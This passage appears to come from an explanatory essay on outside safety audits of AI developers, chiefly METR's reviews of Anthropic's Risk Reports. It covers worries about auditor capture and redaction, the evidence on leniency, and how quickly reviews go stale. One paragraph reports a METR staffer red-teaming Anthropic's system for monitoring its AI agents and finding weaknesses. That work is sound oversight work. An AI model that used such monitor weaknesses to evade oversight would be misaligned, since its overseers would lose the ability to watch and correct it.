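Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside a company will grow too close to its staff. They get a badge and a desk and go for drinks on Fridays, and "the staffers become almost your friends." Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo also thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact findings has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Amodei had said that Anthropic could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects political and business reasons to determine what it cuts.

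Supporters of audits accept that audits help companies expand, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits. They argue that without audits, companies would go on "grading their own homework", and they treat the risk of auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise" as a problem to solve. If a developer really is safe, there is nothing wrong with an audit that helps it do more. The critics' objection then applies only to confidence that the evidence doesn't justify, as when a regulator mistakes the 79% in the Bayes example for 95%.

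Anthropic offers a different defence. It says it can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

METR can best answer the charge that its reviews are a ritual meant to reassure by pointing to its record. In May 2026 it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, which is hard to reconcile with that charge. Two months earlier, one METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new, specific weaknesses for Anthropic to fix.

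Gyges is still right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access and doesn't have to follow its advice. Chiodo's concern is ordinary friendship, which Anthropic's rules on reviewers' personal ties don't cover. The supply-chain study suggests that familiarity does make auditors more lenient, though only by about 4%, and those auditors made short visits rather than sharing an office with the company for months.

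The Gujarat experiment also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Power. The old system was close to a pure ritual, with certificates, forms and yearly reports that the regulator hardly read. It became a fairly good check within two years, often with the same audit firms, once factories could no longer choose their auditors and someone re-checked the results.

Outsiders can't tell whether METR is more like the accurate reviewer or the lenient one, because they can't see how often it would pass an unsafe developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. One such check would be for two teams to review the same Risk Report without seeing each other's work, then publish both reviews. If the reviews differed widely, readers would know not to rely too much on either.

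### How quickly reviews go out of date

A correct review can still be useless if the developer has moved on to a newer model by the time it is published. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report came out 97 and 113 days after the last date the report fully covered. By then, METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Two delays add up here. One is the interval between reviews, and the other is the lag between the date the evidence covers and the date the review appears. On an average day, the evidence behind the latest review is as old as the lag plus half the interval. Using METR's 97 days as a starting point:

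| Interval between reviews | Lag | Average age of the evidence | Age just before the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 97 days | 188 days | 279 days |
| 91 days | 97 days | 143 days | 188 days |
| 182 days | 30 days | 121 days | 212 days |

Cutting the lag to a month does more to lower the average age of the evidence than doubling the number of reviews, and it probably costs less. More frequent reviews are still better at keeping evidence from getting very old. Evaluators who already work inside the company should find it easier to cut the lag, because they can start before the developer finishes its own report.

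Reviewing each model before release would provide evidence in time for the release decision, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company, like METR's four-company pilot, "much more promising" for misalignment.

Frequent reviews can also be rushed. Anthropic doubled the interval between its own rounds of safety tests in 2024 because its staff had been rushing, and outside reviewers know the systems less well than staff do. If qualified reviewers are scarce, doubling the number of reviews could also halve the care each one gets.

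Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically when the conditions no longer hold. A finding that a model can't help build a weapon might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools. Expiry has little effect if developers can carry on without a current review. In Britain, by contrast, most cars more than three years old need a yearly roadworthiness test, and drivers generally can't use a car whose certificate has run out until it passes again. If AI developers needed a current review before each large training run, a slow reviewer would delay them, so they would have a strong reason to supply the evidence quickly.
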